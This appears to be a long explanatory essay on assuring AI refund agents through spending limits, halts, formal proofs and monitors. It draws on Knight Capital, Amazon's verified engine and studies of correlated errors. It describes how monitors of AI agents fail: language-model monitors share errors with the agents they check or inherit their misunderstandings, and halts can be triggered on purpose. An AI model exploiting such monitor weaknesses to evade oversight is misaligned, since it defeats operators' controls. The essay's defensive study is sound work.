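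Spending limits cap losses even if nobody detects the fault. The fleet normally pays out about $3.5 million an hour. If the gate refuses any refund that would take the hourly total above $5 million, a fault that multiplies refunds twentyfold still can't cost more than that in an hour. But a fault that sends the usual amount to the wrong people stays under the limit. Rate limits, such as three refunds per customer per day, can catch some of those cases.

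After a halt, the retailer can roll back to the previous version. For agents, this means restoring the old model, instructions and tools together, because the old instructions may not suit the new model. A rollback doesn't recover money already paid, and conversations in progress may contain promises that the faulty version made. The restored agents would need instructions on whether to honour them.

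The retailer also needs a safe fallback for when the agents are stopped. Stopping everything for an hour would leave 7.2 million decisions waiting. If the retailer held only the irreversible payments, 57,600 would wait, and the agents could continue answering questions. A simple program could still refund unopened goods that the warehouse has already scanned, since those cases require no judgement.

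### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital had no automatic halt when its order-routing software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had updated it for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and the update reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

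Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required one to be checked. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

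After the market opened, the eighth server sent orders continuously without counting the orders that exchanges had already filled. It and later other servers turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake, and lost over $460 million.

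Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but this information never reached the faulty software. Senior staff saw positions building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but their screen did not show the limit, and it was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would probably have acted almost immediately.

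Staff then rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working, thinking it was at fault. Those servers began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the software kept trading while engineers looked for the cause.

The lesson for the refund fleet is to stop payments before diagnosing the fault, and to test a rollback before relying on it. Staged release did little to protect Knight, because nobody checked each stage and the old code caused no trouble until a particular kind of order arrived.

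### Checks before each trade, and the cost of stopping

Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must automatically reject an order before it reaches the market if it:

- would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to duplicate another order;
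- breaks a regulation that applies before the order is placed, such as a ban on trading a particular share.

The broker must control these checks itself and not rely on its customers' assurances. It must also review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, lists similar controls, including a maximum order size and a maximum position during the day.

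The rule counts orders when the broker sends them, not when the trades are completed, because a fast program can place thousands before the first results come back. The refund gate reserves money before paying it for the same reason. One commenter suggested counting only completed trades. The SEC kept its approach but accepted that some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so counting every order in full can greatly overstate the risk. It therefore lets brokers discount open orders using a reasonable model, if they keep checking the model's accuracy.

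A broker can also divide one limit among several exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The broker can't raise the limit at one exchange when the limit at another is unused, so it may reject orders even when the customer's total is well below $1 million. Dividing the refund fleet's daily limit among copies of the gate has the same drawback.

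The rule was in force, but Knight did not follow it. Knight had reviewed its controls for compliance and judged them adequate, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the order-routing software failed. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a system used leftover test data to quote prices, and had fixed only that problem. Knight agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

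Stopping a trading system can do harm. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, calls algorithmic trading firms a major source of liquidity, meaning that other investors depend on them to buy and sell. When one stops, those investors may get worse prices, and the firm may be left with shares it can't sell while their value falls. Chartis Research's *Trading halts and risk management* warns that halting a whole market can make panic worse, because investors rush to sell before the next halt.

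Refund customers have less reason to panic, but a halt still leaves people without money they are owed. If the retailer runs 50 cumulative-sum tests across different products and countries, and each gives one false alarm a year, false alarms will stop the fleet about once a week. Someone who learned what triggers a halt could also stop refunds on purpose, perhaps by flooding the agents with suspicious claims.

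The retailer can reduce this harm by holding more payments, and for longer, only when it has stronger evidence of a fault. After an alarm about one product, it could hold only that product's irreversible payments for an hour while reviewers check a few dozen of them. Exceeding the hourly spending limit is stronger evidence of a serious fault and could justify holding every payment until a person restarts them.

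## Proving properties of the system

A proof covers every input within its assumptions, including inputs that no tester or customer has tried, so it can support a failure limit that would take the retailer too long to verify by testing. Engineers can now produce such proofs for ordinary programs of a few thousand lines, and Amazon relies on one at a far higher volume than the refund fleet handles.

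### One property, proved for every input

Customers of Amazon Web Services write policies that control who may use their data. Each policy is a list of rules that allow or deny certain actions by certain users, sometimes only under a condition. Amazon promises in its documentation that "an explicit deny in any policy overrides any allows".

The refund gate could work the same way. Suppose one rule allows refunds of up to $50 and another denies every refund on an order flagged for fraud. A $40 refund on a flagged order matches both rules, so the gate must refuse it.

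With 20 rules, each of which may allow or deny and may or may not match the request, a tester would have to try 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Changing the names and amounts in the rules produces many more.

A proof covers all of these at once. Chakarov and colleagues specify the engine's answer with a short function:

1. If any deny rule matches the request, answer "explicit deny".
2. Otherwise, if any allow rule matches, answer "allow".
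3. Otherwise, answer "implicit deny".

If a deny rule matches the request, the condition in the first line is true, so the function returns "explicit deny" and never reaches the second line. This argument doesn't depend on how many rules there are or what they contain, so it holds for every list of policies and every request.

So far, this proof covers only the specification. The production program has to be much faster, which makes it more complicated, so the engineers also need to prove that it always gives the same answer as the specification.

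Wildcards show why the specification and the implementation differ. A policy can refer to all files that match "photo-*.jpg", where the star stands for any run of characters. At each star, the specification tries two possibilities: the star ends here, or it takes in one more character. This is easy to understand, but the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Amazon's implementation uses a method whose running time grows only with the square of the length. It has 220 lines, but 111 of them are notes that help the proving software and are removed when the program is compiled. The proving software then checks that both versions agree on every pattern and every text.

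### Amazon's verified authorization engine

By 2019, Amazon's engineers found it hard to be sure that a change to the old engine was safe. The engine handles over a billion calls per second for more than 200 services, so even a very rare mistake would affect customers. They had written it in Java, and the tools for proving properties of Java programs handled some of the features it used poorly. They decided to write a new engine in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs.

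The project took four years. The new engine has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. The engineers also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including the one about denials. Only about a third of the effort went into the specification, the code and the proofs. Another third went into translating Dafny into Java, and the rest into testing.

The translation matters because production runs the Java version. Amazon built its own compiler to produce Java that the old engine's maintainers could read and review. Nobody has proved the compiler correct. The team checked it partly by generating random programs and comparing its results with those of Dafny's standard compiler, and found several bugs this way. The proof also relies on 1,557 lines of assumptions about how Java's standard libraries behave. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the engine can give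 a wrong answer even if the proof is valid.

As well as gaining extra assurance, customers saw the average response time fall by 65%, because the engineers could optimise aggressively and then prove that the answers had not changed.

Proofs are even more useful to an operator that updates its system often. After a fix, the retailer must restart its count of passed tests from zero, but Amazon's engineers can rerun the proofs on the new version in under ten minutes. They optimised the engine several times while comparing it with the old one, and never found a wrong answer caused by an optimisation.

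Proofs need maintenance, though. A proof can stop working after an unrelated change, even when the code is still correct, because the software that searches for proofs is sensitive to small differences. At one stage most changes broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team rewrote the most fragile proofs and cut the number of steps it classed as brittle from 41 to 4.

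The engine is ordinary code, with rules that engineers wrote by hand and no behaviour learned from data. Its success is good evidence that the retailer could prove properties of its policy gate, but it isn't evidence that anyone could do the same for the language model that reads customers' stories.

### Why shadow testing still found errors

The proofs show that the new engine matches its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Amazon wanted the new engine to behave exactly like the old one, and the engineers had to work out what the old one did from its code and documentation.

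The engineers looked for mistakes by running the specification as a program and comparing its answers with the old engine's. Purely random inputs would have been nearly useless, because a random request rarely matches a random policy and both engines would deny it. They therefore wrote generators that usually produced requests and policies that matched. These tests exposed 13 differences, although they exercised only 72% of the branches in the code.

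In 2023 the team ran the new engine in shadow mode, starting with 0.1% of live requests and gradually increasing to all of them. This revealed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification rather than in the proofs or tools.

One of them involved milliseconds, which the engineers had left out of the specification to keep it simple. They reasoned that a policy change takes seconds to spread around the world, so nobody would need that precision. But the old engine used milliseconds, and the two engines sometimes gave different answers.

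For example, suppose a rule allows requests up to 12:00:00.500, and a request arrives at 12:00:00.700. An engine that uses milliseconds refuses the request, but one that drops them compares 12:00:00 with 12:00:00 and allows it. The proof that denials override allows doesn't rule out this error, because that property holds in both engines.

Amazon went through eight shadow versions. The last one agreed with the old engine on all 10¹⁵ live samples. By the 3/*n* bound, the probability of a mismatch is then below three in 10¹⁵ at 95% confidence. The engine handles a billion calls per second, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ a year, so there could still be up to about 95 mismatches a year.

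The limit is this high because 10¹⁵ samples are less than 12 days of the engine's traffic. The true limit is likely to be higher, since the calculation assumes independent samples and live traffic probably contains many near-identical requests. After launch, Amazon ran the old engine as the shadow for a month and again found no differences. If it compared every call in that month, the limit falls to about 26 a year.

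The proof rules out cases where the code departs from the specification, including on inputs that the shadow tests could not cover. It doesn't reduce the figures above for errors in the specification, because it never compares the specification with the old engine. Amazon therefore also needed the shadow tests to detect errors such as the missing milliseconds.

The retailer could not copy the shadow test at this scale because its fleet would take almost 16,000 years to make 10¹⁵ decisions. It also has no old engine whose answers count as correct by definition, so each disagreement would need a judge.

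### Checking a policy when it changes

A verified engine applies a policy correctly even if the policy is a mistake. If a customer accidentally writes a rule that lets anyone read a private file, the engine will let anyone read it. Customers therefore also need a way to check their policies.

Amazon's Zelkova translates an access policy into logical formulas, and a solver then searches for a request that the policy would allow but its owner would not want. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the proof covers every possible request.

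Suppose the refund gate has this policy:

- Allow any refund of up to $500.
- Allow any refund to a gold-level customer.
- Deny any refund on an order flagged for fraud.

The retailer checks whether the policy could ever allow a refund larger than the price of the order. The solver returns an example, such as a $300 refund on a $100 order. The retailer adds a rule that denies any refund above the price and runs the check again. This time the solver confirms that the policy can never allow such a refund, because the new rule overrides both of the rules that allow refunds.

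The retailer has to run this check only when the policy changes. If the policy changes once a week, 52 checks a year would cover all 63 billion decisions. The gate still has to apply the policy to each decision, but that calculation is quick, and customers don't have to wait for the slower search for a proof.

The check handles one request at a time, so it doesn't cover a customer who opens two chats about the same order. An engineer would need to prove separately that the gate updates each order's total atomically.

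Amazon checked Cedar, its newer policy language, in a different way. Cedar's developers wrote an executable specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved important properties of it. They then wrote the production version by hand in Rust and used large numbers of random inputs to test whether the two agree. Chakarov and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Cedar, consider this weaker than their own approach, because the production code could still differ from the specification on an untested input. However, Cedar's developers did not have to build a compiler that produces readable code.

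Operators on Amazon's agent platform now write the rules for their policy gates in Cedar, a policy language that lets them prove some properties of what their agents can do without having to prove anything about the model.

### The neural networks that engineers can verify

A gate can't check whether a photograph of a damaged coat is genuine, so the retailer would also like proofs about the model that does. Researchers have worked on proofs about neural networks for years and compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

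Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. A tool has to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find one for which it fails. The leading tools combine two ideas, which a very small network can illustrate.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and two internal units. One unit computes max(0, *a* − *b*) and the other max(0, *b* − *a*), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

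1. The tool calculates a range for each unit. Both differences are between −1 and 1, so each unit is between 0 and 1, and the output is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property.
2. The tool splits the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1.
3. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the first unit is 0 and the output is again at most 1.

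The property holds in both cases, so it holds for all infinitely many inputs. But each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so the tools depend on calculating ranges tight enough to avoid most of the splitting.

They do this well for small networks. The competition includes 45 networks for choosing how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 units. Three tools solved all 186 problems about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The table shows how the best tool did on several kinds of problem.

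| Task | Parameters in the largest network | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Recognising malware | 1.5 million | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Classifying photographs into 100 types | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| Generating images of a road | 68 million | 5 | 95% |

The difficulty of a problem depends on how many inputs can vary, as well as on the number of parameters (the learned values in a network). The image generator is much larger than the photograph classifier, but only five of its inputs can vary. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies images with about 150,000 pixel values each.

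Most of the properties are also modest. For an image classifier, the usual property is that the answer stays the same when every pixel changes by a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of its full range. This can hold even when the original answer is wrong, as when a network accepts a forged receipt and still accepts it after the pixels change slightly.

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than other networks because they contain more complicated operations. The competition includes two image-classifying transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The models behind today's agents have billions of parameters or more.

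The sentence classifiers are the closest match to the refund fleet. One of them detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting sets of numbers, and use the tool to try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. In 1,080 such problems, the best tools proved the property in 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662.

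A point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples could never occur in a real conversation. The 418 proofs don't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or errors by the language model that produced the numbers. The retailer could use a small verified classifier like this to filter messages, but most of the interpretation of each message would still happen in an unverified part of the system.

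The verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Often nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. They also note that many of the tools' methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so the answer in a borderline case can depend on how the network is run.

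*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to show that tiny changes to the numbers representing the input won't change the model's next token. At one size of change, it succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. A less cautious setting raised this to 54%, but some of those results were false. Even the cautious setting doesn't provide a full proof, because the evidence that it is reliable comes from testing many random changes and finding no errors.

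Even a complete proof of this kind would fall far short of what the retailer needs, because it would cover only one token after one input, while a refund decision depends on hundreds of tokens and on what the customer writes next. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes current attempts to verify language models as mostly probing and testing. It proposes a mathematical link between transformers and weighted automata, which are an older and better understood kind of model. It also proposes a statistical test of whether two models produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. The retailer might one day use such a test to detect that a supplier had changed its model, but the test would not show whether either version handles refunds correctly.

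### Errors in translating the rules

Amazon's experience with milliseconds shows that experts can write a wrong specification even when they have a working program to copy. The retailer would start from a returns policy in ordinary English and might ask a language model to translate it into formal rules.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for making agents provably safe. In their August 2026 survey, they report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a planning language, had the right meaning. PDDL describes what must be true before each action and what the action changes. They warn that incorrect translations often follow the language's grammar perfectly, so a program that checks only the grammar will accept them.

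For instance, the retailer's policy might require that agents refund an item only after the customer has returned it. A correct rule would be:

The agent refunds item *i* on order *o* only if the warehouse has received item *i*.

A model might instead write:

The agent refunds item *i* on order *o* only if the warehouse has received an item from order *o*.

Both are valid formal rules, and an engineer could prove that the gate enforces either one. Under the second, a customer who returns socks can get a refund for a coat from the same order. Staff who know that the gate is "proven correct" may then stop looking for such errors.

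The percentages are weak evidence about refunds because they come from a single benchmark, a planning problem may be harder to translate than one sentence of a returns policy, and newer models may do better. One reviewer selected the survey's 38 studies, although three authors later repeated the selection with good agreement. The survey rates 12 of the studies at high risk of bias and only 6 at low risk.

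The survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as "very low", its lowest rating, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Each of those seven claims rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. The survey is therefore a good reason for the retailer to check every translated rule, but not a reliable estimate of how many will be wrong.

It can copy most of its checks from Amazon. Engineers can try to prove simple statements that should follow from the rules, such as "no refund for an unreturned coat", and a failed proof would expose the socks error. They can also run the rules on past cases that experienced clerks have decided, and investigate every disagreement. The ten reviewers could check the rules against 8,400 cases in one day. They would probably find the socks error if it affected one case in 1,000, but not if it affected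 one in a million.

The comparison with past cases can also reveal an unwritten rule, such as one against refunding a gift card twice, but only if a clerk has already refused such a request.

### Assumptions about the world

Even a correct rule refers to things outside the program. The gate can't directly check whether a coat is in the warehouse, so it checks a database record that is supposed to show whether the coat is there. The proof assumes that this record is accurate.

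Suppose the warehouse marks the wrong item as returned for one in every 100,000 irreversible payments. The fleet makes 1.4 million of these payments a day, so about 14 a day, or 5,000 a year, would be wrong, and all of them would satisfy the formal rule. To keep to one wrong payment a year, the retailer would need the records to be wrong for fewer than about two in a billion payments, and it could establish that only by examining the warehouse.

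The same failure target now applies to a different part of the business. The proof has still helped, because the retailer can now concentrate on the records instead of everything an agent might do. It could add a second scan or weigh each parcel, and measure how often the two checks disagree. But the overall assurance can't be better than the evidence for the records.

Physical processes and people's behaviour are much harder to describe than a returns desk. A proof that agents never pay out on a forged receipt would need a mathematical description of a genuine receipt, covering every shop's printer and every forger's methods. If the description left out one method of forgery, the proof would not apply to receipts forged that way.

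### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers disagree about how far proofs can go in making advanced AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees built from three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

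For the refund gate, the world model would include the order database and the rules for how refunds change it. The specification would be the limit on total refunds, and the verifier would be the software that checks the proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Hypothesis testing library, gives the sceptics' case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

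He argues first that it is impossible to reason usefully about a model's weights. Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and a proof that ignores rounding can be irrelevant to the program that runs. The largest network in the latest competition results has 138 million parameters, which supports his point about size.

However, this objection doesn't apply to proposals that verify actions rather than weights. Kamath and colleagues proved that any tool call their gate returns follows the gate's rules, whichever model proposed it. But such proofs can cover only properties that someone can state in terms of actions and records.

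His second objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather have developers ask directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson similarly argues in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols and can give at best approximate assurance about physical systems.

Supporters can reply that the 2024 proposal already allows for this, because its guarantee of safety is only relative to the world model, which can include uncertainty. A written model is also easier to criticise than an expert's unwritten assumptions. Amazon's engineers left milliseconds out of a specification precise enough for a program to run, and the error showed up when they compared it with real traffic. But they had an old engine to use as a reference. Nobody has such a reference for the effects of a powerful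 AI system on the world, and some of the most important errors could appear only once, when it is too late to correct the model.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove each sequence is safe for humans before producing it. Hatfield-Dodds objects that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of human genetic material does.

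He is surely right that no one can prove this now. A manufacturer could prove something narrower, for example that the machine makes only sequences that an approved screening service has signed. This is a property of ordinary software, much like Amazon's rule about denials, and it would stop someone from bypassing the screening. Biologists would still have to judge whether the service recognises every dangerous sequence.

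Finally, he argues against the idea that developers should use AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He welcomes verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks that a tool which only gives advice is easily turned into an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer. In the refund business, a simple verified program can refund unopened goods that the warehouse has scanned, but the retailer would still need a model, with all its unproven behaviour, to read a complaint about a torn lining.

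AI may at least reduce the work of verification. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built a neural-network verifier called Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Opus 4.8. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck came second among 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Similar help might let a retailer produce in months the kind of proof that took Amazon years. The retailer's staff would still have to decide whether the rule about returned items matches what they intend, and someone would have to check what is in the parcel.

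## Combining tests, monitors and proofs in one argument

No single method covers every failure that matters to the retailer, so it has to use several and combine their results. Multiplying their error rates is valid only if the errors are independent. If the agents wrongly approve one decision in 10,000 and a learned monitor, judging the same cases, would wrongly approve one in 1,000, multiplying gives one undetected failure in 10 million decisions, or about 17 a day.

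That figure is right only if the monitor is no more likely to make a mistake on decisions the agents get wrong than on other decisions. Suppose instead that both make all their mistakes on claims with forged receipts, which are 1% of decisions. The agents approve 1% of these claims and the monitor approves 10%, so their overall error rates are the same as before. But the chance that both are wrong is 1% × 1% × 10%, or one in 100,000, which is 1,728 failures a day. Multiplying the overall error rates gave a figure that was too low by a factor of 100, even though the two mistakes are independent for any particular forged receipt.

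The retailer should multiply the agents' failure probability by the share of the agents' own failures that the monitor misses. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below one in 1,000, it needs 3,000 such failures, all caught by the monitor. If the agents fail once per 10,000 decisions, someone has to judge 30 million decisions to find that many. But if none of those 30 million decisions contained an undetected failure, they would already support a limit of one undetected failure in 10 million decisions for the agents and monitor together, without any multiplication. Burns and Littlewood similarly conclude in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that measuring the dependence between two parts is essentially as hard as testing the whole system as a black box.

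### Separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Cheap code from language models has revived interest in the idea, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. A system that runs once per second then has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be between zero and about one in 100.

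The calculation does not multiply the chance of two versions failing together by any other small number that would reduce it. To claim a failure probability of one in a billion, engineers therefore have to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as much testing as the original problem.

A long test can also be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of three in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

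In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

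The programs were reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. Two or more actually failed together 1,255 times, and eight failed together on two of the inputs.

Using separate universities did not prevent this, since programs from both shared faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees. This oversight caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

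The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. The study was also controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing the study. They had claimed only that the method may help less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless. Burns and Littlewood note that majority voting among three of the programs still brought considerable benefits on average.

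### When the agent and the monitor are both language models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language models make the same errors when judging which of two answers is better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With that correlation and an 8% error rate, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

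Buying the monitor from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. But their comparison covers only six leading models, and the earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, so the question is still open. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

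Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the small models make many more mistakes. A panel that included them reached the right majority verdict 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

Correlations between judges may not hold between an agent and its monitor, because an agent and its monitor have different jobs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) is closer to the retailer's situation because one model solved each problem and another checked the solution. The more similar the two models were, the more likely the checker was to accept a wrong answer.

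A monitor that accepts many wrong answers may simply be lenient. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates leniency from shared errors by comparing how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. The retailer could run the same comparison on refund decisions.

The monitor can also pick up a mistake from what it reads. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how an agent that writes tests after reading another agent's code or explanation may inherit the other agent's misunderstanding and write tests that confirm it. The refund monitor should therefore probably see the receipt and the policy before the agent's reasons for paying.

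### Why the retailer can multiply for a simple gate

A policy gate is simple enough that it may have no flaws, which makes a different calculation possible. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this calculation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in mind. Either of two systems can shut down the plant's reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody could plausibly claim that it is faultless. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so such a claim is at least believable.

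Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never fail in the relevant way, however long it runs. For the refund fleet, let *p*ᴀ be the chance that the agents try to break one of the gate's rules on a random decision. Let *p*ʙ be the chance that the gate is imperfect. A forbidden payment can get through only if the agents attempt it and the gate is imperfect:

P(forbidden payment) ≤ P(agents fail and gate is imperfect)

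= P(agents fail, given that the gate is imperfect) × *p*ʙ

= *p*ᴀ × *p*ʙ

The last step does not work for a learned monitor. If the monitor makes a mistake on a request, the request is probably hard, so the agents are more likely to have failed on it too. But a flaw in the gate's code is there on every request, easy or hard. Learning that the flaw exists gives no information about whether the agents will fail on a given request, so the chance that they will is still *p*ᴀ.

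The retailer also does not need to know how the gate's flaws relate to the agents' mistakes. The calculation already assumes the worst case, in which a flawed gate lets through every forbidden payment, although most real flaws would let through only some of them.

### The bound for the refund fleet

Suppose *p*ᴀ is one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 passed tests to support under the 3/*n* bound, and the retailer puts the chance of a flaw in the gate at one in 1,000. The combined bound is then one in 10 million, or about 17 forbidden payments a day on average. Littlewood and Rushby consider flaw probabilities between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible after thorough analysis, but concede that nobody has experience assessing them.

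There is a 99.9% chance that the gate is perfect and lets through no forbidden payments, and a 0.1% chance that it is flawed and lets through up to 17,280 a day until someone notices. The retailer should therefore not expect to see 17 on any actual day. Running for more days does not average out the two cases, because the retailer has only one gate. A more useful claim is that the gate has a 99.9% chance of keeping forbidden payments within any budget, even one a year.

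The retailer won't know *p*ᴀ or *p*ʙ exactly either. Littlewood and Rushby describe a later result with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the retailer is 95% confident that *p*ᴀ is below one in 10,000 and 99% confident that *p*ʙ is below one in 1,000, it can be 94% confident that their product is below one in 10 million. This holds even if the two doubts are related.

The figure of 17,280 is a ceiling only for ordinary use, because the calculation treats *p*ᴀ as fixed. A customer who discovers a flaw in the gate will send requests that exploit it, and the agents will then fail more often because of that flaw.

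### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the properties that the gate checks, so it leaves out refunds on forged receipts.

It also leaves out causes that affect the agents and the gate together, such as a misunderstanding of the returns policy. Littlewood and Rushby allow for these by adding a probability *C*:

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*ᴀ × *p*ʙ

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, based on practice in Britain's nuclear industry. With that value, the refund fleet's average rises from 17 to about 1,745 wrong payments a day, nearly all of them due to *C*. They argue that a simple monitor can avoid most of this if its rules state directly what must never happen. The remaining risk comes from equipment that both parts share, which for refunds is the order database. The warehouse errors assumed earlier would alone cause about 14 wrong payments a day.

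An Airbus A340 had a shared fault of this kind in 2005. Two computers controlled its fuel pumps, and the one the system rated healthier could not send commands. Two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that device unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms.

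False alarms need their own limit, because reliable agents cannot compensate for a gate that refuses correct payments. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor worked as specified, but its specification wrongly treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast while it stalled repeatedly. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the main displays as the pilots tried to recover.

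Wrongly refusing a refund does far less harm, but the retailer still has to count these refusals, especially because the agents that Sah and colleagues tested often failed to finish a task after a refusal.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. This one covers one version of the refund agents and uses invented results.

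| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents attempt a forbidden payment on at most one decision in 10,000 | 30,000 randomly chosen live requests, run in shadow with no such attempt | Requests keep the same mix | A model update, new instructions or drift |
| The gate lets through no refund above the price and no payout without an identity check | A machine-checked proof, and a comparison of the rules with clerks' past decisions | The rules mean what the retailer intends, and every payment passes through the gate | A new payment tool, a changed rule or one overpayment |
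| Warehouse records are wrong for fewer than one irreversible payment in 100,000 | A second scan of a large sample of parcels | The two scans do not share a fault | New scanning equipment, or more disagreements between scans |
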